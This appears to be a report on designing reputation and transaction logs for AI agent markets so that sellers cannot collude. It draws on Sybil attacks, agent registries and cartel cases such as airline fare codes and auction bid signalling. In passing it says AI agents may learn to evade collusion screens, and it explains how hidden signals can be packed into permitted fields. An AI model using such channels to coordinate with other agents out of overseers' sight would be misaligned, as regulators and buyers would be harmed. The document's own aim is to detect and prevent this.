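An owner with many names can use them to praise itself, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) summarises two results. Douceur showed that no system can realistically prevent these attacks unless a central authority vouches for identities. Cheng and Friedman proved that fake identities can manipulate any "symmetric" reputation score, one that depends only on the pattern of ratings and treats all names alike. A cheat can copy the whole network of ratings with invented names, and the copy of the best-rated agent will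 score as well as the original. Some scores that start from particular trusted agents avoid this problem.

Deposits help less against fake customers than against fraud. If each customer has to lock up 10 before rating anyone, 100 fake customers tie up 1,000. But their owner gets the money back unless caught, so at 10 per cent interest the attack costs only 100 a year. It costs even less if the owner can withdraw one deposit and reuse it for the next name. *Identity Amortization* (2026) studies more generally what an additional identity costs when a system demands resources for each one.

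*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends giving each person at most one root credential and linking every agent to a verified person. The operator of a log can then disregard multiple endorsements from the same owner. This wouldn't stop two separate owners from endorsing each other. Companies can also set up subsidiaries, so the operator would have to check who controls them.

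### How rivals identify a pseudonym

Giving each carrier one lasting pseudonym prevents a cheat from starting again under a new name, but it hides very little in a market of five. If the four loyal carriers tell each other their pseudonyms, the remaining one must belong to the fifth. This is the same kind of subtraction that recovers a carrier's volume from a market total.

A carrier working alone knows only its own pseudonym, which leaves 24 ways to match the other four names to their owners. Ordinary business knowledge can quickly reduce that number. Perhaps only one carrier serves the islands, only one works on Sundays, and one has far more vans than the rest.

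Test orders are even more reliable. Suppose each record shows the delivery hour and one of 50 districts, and each carrier spreads its 1,000 weekly deliveries evenly across hours and districts. A rival orders a delivery from the fifth carrier and looks for the matching record. Each of the three wrong pseudonyms has about an 11 per cent chance of having a matching record by coincidence, so one order identifies the fifth carrier 70 per cent of the time, and two orders do so 96 per cent of the time.

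Removing the hour and district would prevent this, but a shipper that hires Heron, or a rival posing as a shipper, will still see whose van arrives. Agents that sell only digital services may be able to hide their owners for longer.

### Splitting, changing or hiding the name

A carrier could use a separate name in each market. Friedman and Resnick note that narrow arenas protect privacy because nobody can connect what a person does in one with what they do in another, but that a bad reputation then doesn't follow the person from one arena to the next.

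Suppose the carrier's business is divided equally among five markets, so that it can steal 20,000 in each and earns a premium of 1,000 a week in each. If it uses one name everywhere and cheats in one market, it loses the premium in all five, and four weeks of distrust are enough to deter it. If it uses a separate name in each market, it loses only one premium, and deterring it takes 20 weeks. The difference disappears if the carrier can cheat in all five markets at once, because it then steals 100,000 and loses 5,000 a week either way.

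The operator could instead change names every quarter. If each carrier's record also restarts, a good name is worth at most 13 weeks of premium, or 65,000, so stealing 100,000 is always profitable. If the operator transfers the score to the new name, rivals can link the two names by matching scores, such as 97.3 per cent. Rounding scores to whole percentages and changing all names on the same date would make this harder, but two test orders would usually be enough to identify the carrier again.

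An unlinkable credential proves something about its holder without letting readers connect one use with another. An operator could build a simple version from blind signatures. It would reserve one key for carriers that are on time at least 95 per cent of the time, and use that key to sign a batch of single-use tokens for each of them. A shipper could check the signature without seeing the carrier's history.

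The shipper would have to trust the operator's calculation, and a carrier that became careless could keep using its tokens until they expired. Complaints would also need a separate way to reach the operator, because the tokens don't show which carrier is at fault.

| Naming rule | What shippers lose | What rivals can still do |
|---|---|---|
| One lasting name | Nothing | Follow a carrier once they identify it |
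| One name per market | Warnings from other markets | Follow a carrier within each market |
| New name each quarter, new record | Most of the deterrent against fraud | Identify the carrier again each quarter |
| New name each quarter, same score | The older records behind the score | Match scores or place test orders |
| Credential for a score band | Everything except the band | Learn the band |

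More flexible credentials, which let holders prove any fact in their records, would allow a cartel to require each member to prove that its average price last month was 120. The operator should therefore certify only a few fixed statements about performance. In the five-carrier market, it could get nearly the same result more simply by publishing each carrier's real name next to a rounded punctuality score.

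### What agent registries do

The registries now in use mostly give agents lasting names without checking who owns them. The Ethereum standard ERC-8004 represents each agent as a token that its owner can transfer. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes a similar standard, ERC-7662, which lets owners list their agent tokens on existing marketplaces.

A cheat could therefore buy a name with a good record. But Friedman and Resnick cite a model by Tadelis in which the chance to sell a name keeps its owner honest until the owner leaves. A good name is worth up to 65,000 to a carrier that would otherwise face 13 weeks of distrust, so even an agent with only a month left has a reason to protect its name.

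The feedback rules in *ERC-8004* have loosened. In the first draft (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), an agent that accepted a task authorised its customer to rate it. Ethereum's later draft kept this rule, with the caveat that "Sybil attacks are still possible". *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* reports that in the contracts now running, anyone except an agent's registered owner or operators can rate the agent without evidence of a purchase. An owner can get around this restriction by opening a new wallet.

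That study measured the results on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback with no payment proof or task link | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no feedback if flagged reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
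| Median cost of raising a score to 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Registrations are therefore a poor guide to the number of working agents, though they keep increasing. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin and Chen, 2026) analysed 386,665 identities, and *AgentValve* reports more than 550,000 registrations by October 2026.

The flagged shares are less certain than the costs. The study flagged reviewers whose wallets were first funded from the same source, but an exchange may also fund the wallets of unrelated customers. BNB Smart Chain also had only 76 reviewers. The flagged reviews did not always raise scores. For agents that also had other feedback, removing the flagged reviews lowered the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but raised it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

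Cheap ratings could also give a cartel a new way to punish its members. The registry accepts enormous numbers as ratings, and its built-in summary is a plain average. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce its score to zero. If shippers relied on that average, four loyal carriers could ruin a price cutter's reputation for a few cents instead of each losing 20,000 a week in a price war. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* recommends medians, fixed scales and a limit on each reviewer's influence, which would make such an attack much harder.

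It also recommends that each rating refer to a real transaction, such as a payment. This would make fake feedback more expensive, but payments on these blockchains are public. If a shipper pays a carrier's own wallet directly, anyone can see both wallets and the amount, so a proof of payment could lead rivals to the 118. The researchers couldn't reliably match payments to agents that shared a wallet or used a common escrow account, so carriers could use the same arrangements to hide their prices.

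An operator could avoid the conflict by checking payments privately and publishing only that a rating came from a real customer. The system Hu and colleagues propose has most of the parts for this. A certificate authority confirms each agent's identity, agents sign the records they send to the regulator's database, and the regulator can confiscate deposits and revoke permissions. A signature shows who submitted a record but not whether the record is true, so the regulator would still have to compare the record with the payment.

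*AgentValve* instead limits how much honest agents can lose to fake ones. Agents extend limited amounts of trust to each other, and a payment can only pass along a chain of agents with enough unused trust. If honest agents extend a total of 20 to a cheat and its fake identities, the honest agents can have at most 20 at risk at any time, even if the fakes claim to trust each other with thousands. A good review frees the trust for reuse, and a bad one removes it permanently. In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, losses stayed within the limit.

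New providers have to pay a fee for their first connection. The system works out its chains from public blockchain data, where a carrier's rivals could also study its customers and payments.

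## Who may read which records

A public blockchain shows every reader the same thing, so a rival learns as much from it as a shipper does. An operator that runs its own log can instead give each group of readers only what it needs:

| Reader | What it needs | What it shouldn't get |
|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | Its own full record, to correct mistakes | A signed copy to show to others |
| Its current counterparty | Its punctuality, before they agree a deal | Its other customers and their prices |
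| All buyers | Enough to draw up a shortlist | Job counts |
| Rival sellers | Their own records | Prices or volumes of competitors |
| The neutral operator | Every field, to calculate scores | A share in the sellers' profits |
| The regulator | Full records, including prices | Permission to publish them |

A carrier has to see its own entries to dispute blame for a late delivery that was the shipper's fault. But if the operator signs the carrier's copy of those entries, a cartel can demand a copy every week as proof that the carrier charged 120. An unsigned copy proves much less, because anyone can type 120 into it.

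The groups also overlap. A carrier that subcontracts a delivery is a buyer as well as a rival, and it needs to know whether the subcontractor is reliable. The operator therefore has to decide access to scores deal by deal, rather than block carriers from reading them altogether.

### Access on demand

Under access on demand, a shipper's agent sees a carrier's score only when the two are discussing a deal:

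1. The shipper's agent proposes a job.
2. The carrier's agent agrees to quote and permits the log to release its score to that shipper.
3. The log checks the permission, sends the score and keeps a note of the request.
4. The permission expires when the two agree or give up.

This stops rivals from downloading every score each night and looking for changes. It also slows down shippers, who have to approach a carrier before learning that it is unreliable.

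A rival can get around it by opening an account as a shipper, or by asking a friendly shop to make the request. If the operator releases scores only to shippers that pay for a delivery, reading the other four carriers' scores would cost about 480 a week, which is little for a carrier that earns 20,000 a week from the cartel. The rival would also get four quotes, and might discover the 118 without the log.

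Access on demand limits bulk reading but can't keep a score from a determined rival. It suits fields that a rival could read without causing harm, such as a rounded yearly punctuality rate. The operator must also protect its record of who asked about whom. A carrier that knew its regular customer was looking at a competitor could match the competitor's offer before the customer left.

### Shut sellers out, or let buyers in?

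There is more disagreement about who should see prices than about who should see punctuality records. One remedy is to keep sellers from seeing competitors' prices, as the RealPage settlement mostly does. Another is to give buyers the same data, as Agri Stats must do by selling its reports to anyone. The case for openness is that buyers who can compare prices will reward a seller that cuts them, but rivals can read the same figures. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) notes that transparency helps to fight corruption but also lets firms monitor each other's prices. Experience with concrete and petrol shows that the benefit to buyers can be larger or smaller than the harm from rivals seeing each other's prices.

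### Danish concrete

In October 1993, the Danish competition authority decided to publish what individual plants really charged for ready-mixed concrete. The plants posted list prices but gave customers confidential discounts, which averaged a quarter or more off the list price. The authority hoped builders would use the figures to find better deals.

*Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) tracked the prices of two standard grades at 18 plants in three regions. For each plant, the authority published the list price, the average price and the average of the five lowest prices, usually three months late. Average prices rose 15 to 20 per cent within a year, while general inflation was 1 to 2 per cent.

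The change was clearest around Aarhus, the second-largest city, where four plants supplied nearly the whole market. The January figures came out on April 8, 1994, and prices there rose by 20 to 25 per cent between April and July. The plants' prices had at first varied by up to 30 per cent around their average, but they ended up within about 2 to 4 per cent of it because the plants had stopped giving their largest discounts.

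Albaek and colleagues doubt that the recovery in construction at the time explains the jump. Concrete output rose by almost 20 per cent in 1994 but was still below its 1991 level. In 1987, when output was over 50 per cent higher, plants had used only about 41 per cent of their production capacity. Wages and energy prices hardly moved, and cement became cheaper.

The study has no prices from before 1994 and no region without publication for comparison. The Aarhus region also made up about 70 per cent of the national index, and prices rose much less in the other two regions. The smaller rises fit the theory, because the published figures covered only half the plants around Copenhagen, and the plants in Northern Jutland were too far apart to compete much. But the evidence still comes largely from one city. The authority stopped publishing the prices in December 1996.

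Builders could read every figure the plants could, but equal access didn't protect them. The market resembles that of the five carriers, since usually fewer than five plants can serve a given customer. The authority took its figures from actual invoices, which avoided the false reports that Stigler worried about.

### Chilean petrol

In 2012, Chile required petrol stations to post their prices on a government website and update them within 15 minutes of any change at the pump. Regions joined in stages between March and July, so *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?* (Luco, 2019) could compare cities where the website was already running with cities where it wasn't. Disclosure raised stations' margins by 9 per cent on average.

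The effect varied by neighbourhood, with margins rising by around 12 per cent in the poorest and falling by 4 per cent in the richest. Luco attributes this mainly to differences in how much drivers searched, which he measured using data from a smartphone app that recorded where people looked up prices. Margins first rose as searching increased from a low level, but they were lower where people searched a lot.

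This link with searching is less certain than the average effect because the app data don't separate drivers from station managers checking on rivals. Drivers may also have started using the app because of the prices they expected.

A driver who filled a 50-litre tank every week would have saved only 8 to 38 dollars a year by using the cheapest station nearby instead of a random one. According to Luco's rough calculation, the average station made about 27,000 dollars more in 2013. A station therefore had a much stronger reason to watch the website than its customers did.

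### German petrol

Germany introduced a similar rule in 2013, with the opposite result. Stations must report every price change in real time to a database run by the Federal Cartel Office. App and website operators get the data free if they pass it on to consumers, and within a year the office listed 44 such operators.

Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter (2026), in *When Does Mandatory Price Disclosure Lower Prices?*, compared German prices with those in France, where the policy didn't change. According to Montag's summary, petrol became 4 to 6 cents a litre cheaper and diesel 2 to 4 cents. These reductions are large relative to stations' margins, which were only around 10 cents.

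Diesel drivers used the apps more, but petrol prices fell further. Montag argues that diesel drivers had less to learn because they drive about twice as far and so already paid attention to prices. Prices fell least at filling stations with no rival within five kilometres, and fell further where local radio read them out. The filling stations themselves learned little from the database because, as the Cartel Office had found, they already knew each other's prices very well.

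Not everybody agrees that the database helped. Forecourt Trader reports that Jürgen Doetsch, who manages a chain of 100 German stations, told its 2026 conference that average prices hadn't changed meaningfully. Stations now change their prices 20 times a day or more and use automated systems to watch their neighbours. His experience is useful, but it can't show what prices would have been without the database, which is what the comparison with France is for. Bernhardt, Breiderhoff and Dewenter (2025) found in *New Evidence on Price Effects of Transparency Regulations in European Fuel Markets* that results varied considerably between Austria, France and Germany, and that France's own transparency rules didn't noticeably change prices.

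Sellers may also need time to learn to use published data. In Perth, Australia, petrol stations had to report the next day's prices to the authorities each day. Luco cites a study that found the stations took 12 years to learn to coordinate their prices through this scheme.

Simplifying search isn't always enough, either. In 2026, a new German rule made the timing of price changes more predictable. DICE, a research institute in Düsseldorf, reports that petrol margins then rose by about six cents a litre. *Predictable Prices Higher Margins* (2026) also finds that the reform simplified search but raised average margins. Its data cover only four weeks when energy costs were high, so the lasting effect could be quite different.

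### Australian petrol

Australia's five largest petrol retailers sent their stations' prices to a company called Informed Sources every 15 or 30 minutes. Each retailer could see the others' prices, but drivers couldn't. The competition authority sued in 2014, alleging that retailers used the service to propose price increases, check whether rivals followed and punish those that didn't.

The settlement of December 2015 combined the two remedies. Informed Sources had to offer its data to app developers and others on reasonable commercial terms, and one retailer, Coles, agreed to leave the service in April 2016. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, found that neither part worked as intended. Drivers' choice of apps hardly changed. Informed Sources sent people every day to record prices at about three-quarters of Coles's stations in Melbourne,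 so the other four retailers could still follow Coles's prices, while Coles lost its detailed and rapid view of theirs.

After Coles left, margins rose by 5.9 cents a litre at its stations and by 3.4 cents at its rivals', or roughly 50 per cent. Coles's market share fell by a third. Its profit rose by 4 per cent, while its rivals' profits rose by 38 to 77 per cent.

Byrne and colleagues argue that Coles had in effect committed itself to its prices, because it could no longer respond quickly. Their simple model has two sellers in different places, and customers who weigh price against distance. Here is how it works for two carriers with 2,000 deliveries a week between them, a cost of 100 per delivery, and shippers who mind distance enough to support a competitive price of 120:

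| | Each carrier, if both set prices together | Carrier that commits first | Carrier that sees this price and responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 120 | 130 | 125 |
| Deliveries | 1,000 | 750 | 1,250 |
| Weekly profit | 20,000 | 22,500 | 31,250 |

The carrier that commits first charges more because it expects the other to raise its price too. Both earn more than before without forming a cartel, and the carrier with better information gains more.

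The case shows the danger of removing a single reader. It can't show what happens when every seller loses access, because all four remaining retailers continued to share their prices. It also doesn't test openness to buyers, because drivers got no useful new access. The estimates depend on the timing of Coles's departure, though they allow for wholesale costs, and Byrne and colleagues found no other major market shock in that period. Three of the five researchers had worked on the court case, two for the competition authority and one for the retailer 7-Eleven.

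### Why the results differ

A carrier thinking of cutting its price cares how many customers it will win and how soon its rivals will notice. Publishing prices can affect both. Suppose a quarter of shippers compare quotes. A cut to 118 then wins the fifth carrier a quarter of its rivals' 4,000 deliveries, which raises its profit by 16,000 a week, as in the original example. If 90 per cent compared quotes, it would win 3,600 deliveries and gain 62,800 a week. Its total gain also depends on how long the cut stays secret:

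| Who uses the published prices | Shippers comparing quotes | Rivals notice after | Total gain from the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, because prices are secret | 25% | 4 weeks | 64,000 |
| Only rivals | 25% | 1 day | 2,300 |
| Rivals and shippers | 90% | 1 day | 9,000 |

Danish concrete prices had been secret, and publishing them seems to have helped rival producers much more than builders. German stations already knew each other's prices, so the apps mainly increased the number of drivers who compared them, which made price cuts more rewarding. In Chile, the outcome depended on whether enough local drivers checked the website.

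Price signs on Italian motorways are another case in which buyers probably learned more than sellers. *Price Uncertainty and Market Power in Retail Gasoline* describes how drivers knew none of the prices ahead until a single sign showed them the prices at the next four stations. Luco cites a study that found such signs reduced margins by 20 per cent on average.

Equal access could leave shippers worse off even if they use it well, which limits the argument for openness. In the table, if secret prices become public and nearly all shippers start comparing quotes, a firm's gain from cutting its price still falls from 64,000 to 9,000. These figures show only whether the incentive to cut prices rises or falls. A long-lived firm with future cartel profits worth about 10 million wouldn't cut its price for any of these gains.

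Carriers negotiate prices in private, like the concrete plants and unlike petrol stations, which display theirs at the roadside. A shopping agent can ask all five carriers for quotes in seconds, so it would learn little from a published price list, while the carriers would learn a lot. It therefore seems safer to hide the price field from both buyers and sellers. Opening it to buyers makes more sense if an investigation finds that sellers already track each other closely, as the Cartel Office found in Germany.

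### Bond trades in layers

American bond trading has used different levels of access to trade records since 2002. FINRA, the industry body that oversees brokers, runs a reporting system called TRACE. Dealers must report each corporate bond trade to it, normally within 15 minutes, including the price, the exact size and who was involved. FINRA uses these full reports to look for misconduct.

The public quickly sees a bond trade's price and time but not the dealer's name. It also doesn't see the exact size of a trade above $5 million, or above $1 million for riskier bonds, until FINRA releases it six months later. Academic researchers can get a version of the records that replaces dealers' names with codes, once the trades are three years old.

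*Market Transparency, Liquidity Externalities, and Institutional Trading Costs in Corporate Bonds* (Bessembinder, Maxwell and Venkataraman, 2006) estimated that institutions' trading costs fell by about half for bonds whose trades became public through TRACE, and by about 20 per cent for other bonds. The paper suggests that better information about some bonds helped investors to value the rest. But if costs were falling anyway, TRACE reduced them by less than half.

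Openness may have discouraged some trading. *The Effects of Mandatory Transparency in Financial Market Design* (Asquith, Covert and Pathak, 2013) compared groups of bonds that joined the public feed at different times. In the last group, mostly riskier bonds, daily price variation fell by 24.7 per cent and trading activity by 41.3 per cent.

An agent log could copy TRACE's layers of access but not its choice of fields. Bond investors had few ways to compare prices before 2002, and TRACE gave them one. If a delivery log published prices as quickly, the four loyal carriers would see the price of 118 within minutes. Hiding the price cutter's name would help it only if the other carriers couldn't work out who it was.

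### What a regulator can look for

A regulator with full records can use screens, which are statistical tests for patterns that collusion tends to produce. According to Idowu and colleagues, regulators of electricity markets look for prices that move closer together and for generators that hold back capacity at the same time. In public procurement, tests of how bids are distributed and whether firms take turns winning have separated known cartels from competitive tenders. Some screens work even when only a few bidders collude.

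The regulator could run two other tests on a delivery log. If carriers compensate each other through fake subcontracting, money will flow from those that sold too much to those that sold too little. If they divide up customers, few shippers will change carrier even when a cheaper quote is available. The regulator needs names, prices and volumes together to run either test.

Prices can also move closer together for innocent reasons. They converged in Aarhus, Denmark, as the lowest prices rose towards the average, and in Germany as the average fell towards the lowest prices. A regulator that only measured how much prices vary would have flagged both cases in the same way, but one with full price records and some information on costs could have distinguished them.

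Even a good screen produces many false alarms if cartels are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 local markets contain a cartel, and the screen detects 80 per cent of cartels but flags 5 per cent of competitive markets. It will flag 16 cartels and 49 competitive markets. Idowu and colleagues therefore describe screening as the step before an audit, in which investigators examine the flagged cases in detail. They also warn that AI agents may learn to avoid detection, so the regulator should keep the exact tests secret.

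### Proving that nothing is missing

Screens can fail if the operator or its members leave out awkward records. The hashes in Hu and colleagues' proposed system can reveal changes to submitted records, but not missing ones. To find missing records, the regulator needs an independent source, such as bank payments. If 1 per cent of deliveries are missing from the log and the regulator checks 300 randomly chosen payments against it, the regulator has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one gap.

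The operator can also give each shipper a receipt, so shippers can check that the log contains their orders. The receipts shouldn't have consecutive numbers. A rival that placed two orders a week apart and received numbers 10,000 and 15,000 would learn that shippers had placed about 5,000 orders that week. Random numbers avoid this, and the regulator can keep the true sequence.

The U.S. Department of Justice says that Agri Stats typically required processors to submit data for all their facilities before they could receive its reports, which prevented them from hiding selected plants. A regulator would want the same rule for a shared log, but complete records are also more useful to a cartel if competitors can read the results.

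### Leaks and an operator that serves its members

A regulator's copy of the log would contain every price next to every name, so a single leak could give a cartel years of reliable evidence. The operator could reduce this risk by keeping the records itself and letting the regulator search them. But then the operator would see which carriers the regulator suspected, and could warn them. The regulator could hide its suspicions by also searching records for randomly chosen carriers and weeks.

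Confidentiality rules have to bind the regulator as well. Nobody had to steal the Danish concrete prices, because the competition authority published them itself.

An operator that depends on sellers for its income has a reason to give them what they want, as Informed Sources did when it collected Coles's prices by hand. A rule that only bars members from submitting a field can therefore fail if the operator can get the same information elsewhere. For an agent log, the rule should also bar the operator from collecting or estimating withheld fields for its members.

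Charging shippers as well as carriers would make the operator less dependent on one side, though large carriers might still pay most of the fees. Outside inspection is also necessary, and it may have to continue after the operator's formal obligations end. The Agri Stats judgment lasts ten years unless the court ends or extends it, and for four years after that, the government can still bring a case over violations it discovers late. Inspectors can also become too close to the industry. Idowu and colleagues note that regulators who deal with the same insiders for years may start to think like them, which is why some agencies regularly move staff to other work.

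## Hidden signals in permitted fields

Even if an operator hides prices and volumes from rivals, they can still negotiate through the log's other fields. An agent that can freely choose a field's value can put a message there as well as a fact. Ratings can reveal prices by accident, but these messages are deliberate. For example, a carrier that explains a late delivery with the comment "Driver held up at 125 Monday Street" might be telling its rivals to charge 125 from Monday. In two American cases from the 1990s, competitors signaled to each other using dates, codes and the last digits of prices.

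### Fares that nobody could buy

The Airline Tariff Publishing Company, which the airlines owned, collected fares from virtually every domestic carrier and sent them to the airlines and to travel agents' reservation systems. An airline could attach up to two footnotes to a fare, each with a short code such as "A" or "32". A footnote could contain a first ticket date, when the fare was due to go on sale, or a last ticket date, when it was due to end. Airlines could change these dates whenever they liked.

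The Department of Justice's *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company, et al* (1994) alleges that eight airlines used these fields to fix prices between 1988 and 1990. A typical negotiation went as follows:

1. One airline filed a higher fare with a first ticket date in the future.
2. Rivals that agreed filed the same fare with the same date, and the others filed counterproposals.
3. The airlines kept postponing the date until all the important ones had filed the same increase.
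4. On that date, they all raised their fares.

Airlines could propose a fare increase at no cost because passengers kept buying tickets at the old fare. They used a shared footnote code to show which fares belonged to the same proposal.

The codes also helped airlines punish rivals for discounting. In April 1989, American offered discounts on a few flights between Dallas and Chicago, and Delta offered them on all of its flights. American matched Delta's discounts but set a last ticket date only a few days away. It then filed the same fares, with the same footnote code and date, between Dallas and Atlanta, two of Delta's hubs. A Delta employee called this an "obvious retaliation". Delta restricted its discounts to two flights, and American withdrew the Atlanta fares. The price of a round trip between Dallas and Chicago rose by up to $138 for many travellers. Without the matching codes, other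 airlines might have mistaken American's Atlanta fares for an ordinary price cut and retaliated against American.

The government identified more than 50 such agreements. Its economic expert studied 29 of the 400 routes that one agreement covered and estimated that passengers on those 29 paid at least $11 million extra. The airlines settled without a trial and without admitting wrongdoing, so no court tested this figure.

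The ticket dates were little use to passengers because they were wrong 54 per cent of the time, and travel agents couldn't see the footnote codes. Log designers can apply the same test by looking for fields that buyers can't see or can't rely on, since sellers may be using those fields to signal each other.

The settlement left each airline free to set its own fares but restricted how it could present them. Most of these rules would also suit a delivery log:

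| Rule for airline fares | Similar rule for a delivery log |
|---|---|
| No fares with a future start date | No entries about future prices or plans |
| No empty footnotes, and no two with the same content | One code for each meaning |
| Fare codes show only the class and terms of a fare | No codes that agents invent |
| No fares filed solely to communicate | No records without a real delivery |
| Airlines get updates no sooner than reservation systems do | Rivals get updates no sooner than shippers do |

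The rules may have done little to reduce collusion. Miller (2010), in *Did the Airline Tariff Publishing Case Reduce Collusion?*, compared parts of the market that the case was likely to affect with parts where an effect was less likely. Fares fell in response to the investigation but rose again after the settlement, and Miller concludes that the case had "at best a temporary effect" on collusion. The airlines may have lowered their fares because investigators were watching. After the settlement, they could still see each other's current fares, so they didn't need the footnotes to notice a price cut.

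### Bids that ended in a market number

In August 1996, the US Federal Communications Commission began auctioning 1,479 mobile phone licences, three for each of 493 numbered markets. After each round, it published every bid and the bidder's name. Bids were often in the millions, but bidders entered them in whole dollars, so they could put a market's number in the last three digits at a cost of less than $1,000.

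Mercury PCS wanted a licence for Lubbock, Texas, which was market 264. Its only remaining rival there was High Plains Wireless, which had long been the highest bidder in Amarillo, market 013. The Federal Register (1998) lists the bids, and five of Mercury's ended in the number of the other market:

| Round | Where Mercury bid | Amount | Market named by the last three digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117 | Lubbock | $1,375,013 | Amarillo |
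| 121 | Amarillo | $1,615,264 | Lubbock |
| 123 | Lubbock | $1,922,013 | Amarillo |
| 125 | Amarillo | $1,866,264 | Lubbock |
| 127 | Lubbock | $2,326,013 | Amarillo |

High Plains outbid Mercury after each of the first four bids. After the fifth, High Plains stopped bidding for Lubbock, and Mercury stopped bidding for Amarillo. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, High Plains had been willing to pay more for Lubbock. A bid for Amarillo could have had an innocent explanation, such as a change of business plan, but ending it in 264, Lubbock's market number, made its purpose clear.

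Cramton and Schwartz (1999), in *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, searched all 23,157 bids for codes and for retaliation without codes. Six of the 153 bidders signalled regularly, and they won about 40 per cent of the spectrum, measured by population. The government lost only an estimated $12 million to $18 million, out of more than $2 billion, on the licences that bidders won by signalling successfully. But for two of the three groups of licences, the six paid an average of $3.06 per resident, while other bidders paid $4.41, after adjusting for differences between markets.

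Cramton and Schwartz suspect that the threat of retaliation kept rivals away from many licences without anyone having to send a signal. That would explain both results, but the six bidders may also have been better at finding bargains.

Bidders who used codes succeeded in 12 of 23 attempts, and those who retaliated without codes succeeded in 7 of 14, so the codes made little difference to the success rate. The figure for uncoded retaliation may be too low, because Cramton and Schwartz left out some cases that worked immediately and might have been coincidences. Retaliation can work without a code because a rival that loses a licence just after outbidding somebody elsewhere can often guess why.

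The Commission warned bidders about trailing digits in December 1996 and later fined Mercury $650,000. Mercury contested the fine and called the codes "gamesmanship", according to RCR Wireless' *Mercury to Fight $650,000 Fine from FCC in Bid-Signaling Case*. The Justice Department's settlement banned Mercury from including in future bids "any number, letter, code or description" that identified or linked licences, unless the Commission required it. The Commission also made bidders choose amounts from a short menu instead of typing their own.

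### Measuring the opening in bits

A field's capacity for hidden messages, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the number of values an agent can choose without changing what the entry means. Two such values give one bit, enough for a yes or a no, and each further bit doubles the number of possible messages.

The last three digits of a bid could take 1,000 values (10.0 bits), so one bid was enough to name any of 493 markets (8.9 bits). The first bid menus offered nine amounts (3.2 bits). Three bids could still name a market, since they allowed 729 combinations, but the highest amount was typically 80 to 90 per cent above the previous bid, so a message could be very expensive. By 2008, menus offered only three amounts (1.6 bits) or one (0 bits).

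Bajari and Yeo (2008), in *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions*, found that 48.7 per cent of bids were above the minimum in an auction where bidders typed their amounts. In three later auctions, where bidders chose from a menu of amounts, they rarely chose more than the minimum, and the share was 1.5 per cent or less. The auctions also differed in their licences and bidders, which may explain part of the drop.

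The 2008 auction hid bidders' names as well. Using the strictest definition, Bajari and Yeo counted 17 bouts of apparent retaliation in it and 38 in the 2006 auction, which published names. The 2008 auction had more than twice as many bids, so even if all 17 bouts were coincidences, the same rate per bid would explain only about eight of the 38. Hiding names seems to have reduced retaliation, but the five carriers would find it much easier than the auction's bidders to work out who was who.

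### A late-delivery report before and after

Suppose a log asks carriers to report their own late deliveries and publishes each report with four fields. The operator then removes comments, rounds refunds, shortens the list of causes and replaces exact filing times with daily batches. Here is how much choice a carrier has when it reports one traffic jam:

| Field | Choice before | Bits | Choice after | Bits |
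|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | 20 places where two wordings sound equally natural | 20.0 | None | 0 |
| Refund | Any amount from 14.50 to 15.49 | 6.6 | 10 or 20, after rounding to the nearest 10 | 1 |
| Cause | Eight entries that fit | 3.0 | Two categories that fit | 1 |
| Filing time | Any second within 24 hours | 16.4 | Either of two daily batches | 1 |
| Total | | 46.0 | | 3 |

A carrier can still choose which side of a rounding or date boundary its report falls on. A refund of 14.99 appears as 10 and a refund of 15.00 as 20, so changing the refund by a penny changes the logged value. A 24-hour reporting deadline usually covers parts of two days, so the carrier can also choose the date of its report. The operator can remove both choices by leaving out the refund and sorting reports by delivery date.

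Three bits allow only eight different messages, but a carrier files many reports. A carrier with 1,000 deliveries a week, 3 per cent of them late, would file 30 reports. Those reports could carry about 1,380 bits a week in the old format and 90 in the new one. If the operator releases each carrier's reports weekly in random order, rivals can see only how many reports contain each of the eight combinations. That leaves about 10 million possible sets of counts, or 23 bits.

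A cartel could propose a price and a start date with only seven bits, using five to choose a price from 100 to 131 and two to choose one of the next four weeks. The carrier could therefore make three complete proposals a week, and each rival could accept or reject a proposal with one bit.

The carriers would first have to agree on what the combinations mean. Bidders in the spectrum auction could guess the codes because they all had the same numbered list of markets, but nobody would guess that "traffic" and a refund of 20 meant a price of 125. A tight format is therefore a bigger obstacle to carriers that haven't talked than to those that have. Researchers have observed hidden signalling between AI agents in experiments, so an operator shouldn't assume that agents won't find a code.

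Publishing only a yearly score removes nearly all of this room for hidden signals. A carrier with 52,000 deliveries a year and an on-time rate of exactly 97 per cent would have to make about 260 more of them late to lower its rounded score to 96, and could send only one very short message a year this way.

### What fixed categories leave out

Restricting the format also removes information that shippers need. Suppose two carriers have each lost five disputes in the category "damage", one for scratching garden furniture and the other for dropping pianos. A shipper with a piano would want to know which carrier dropped them, and the comments would have included that. The category "address problem" is also ambiguous, since it could mean that the shop gave the wrong street or that the driver misread the address. AI agents may need the explanations too. In an experiment by Zhu and colleagues, cooperation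 fell after a single digit replaced written messages.

A longer list of categories can restore some of this detail without giving carriers more room to signal, because the number of bits a carrier can send depends on how many entries fit the same event. A carrier can send no bits through its choice of category if the log has 40 precisely defined categories and exactly one fits each dispute, but it can send one bit if the log has four vague categories and two of them fit. A wordy category such as "The driver went to the wrong address although the order gave the right one" leaves the carrier less choice than "address problem". The operator could test its definitions by asking two people to classify the same disputes separately and rewriting the definitions on which they often disagree.

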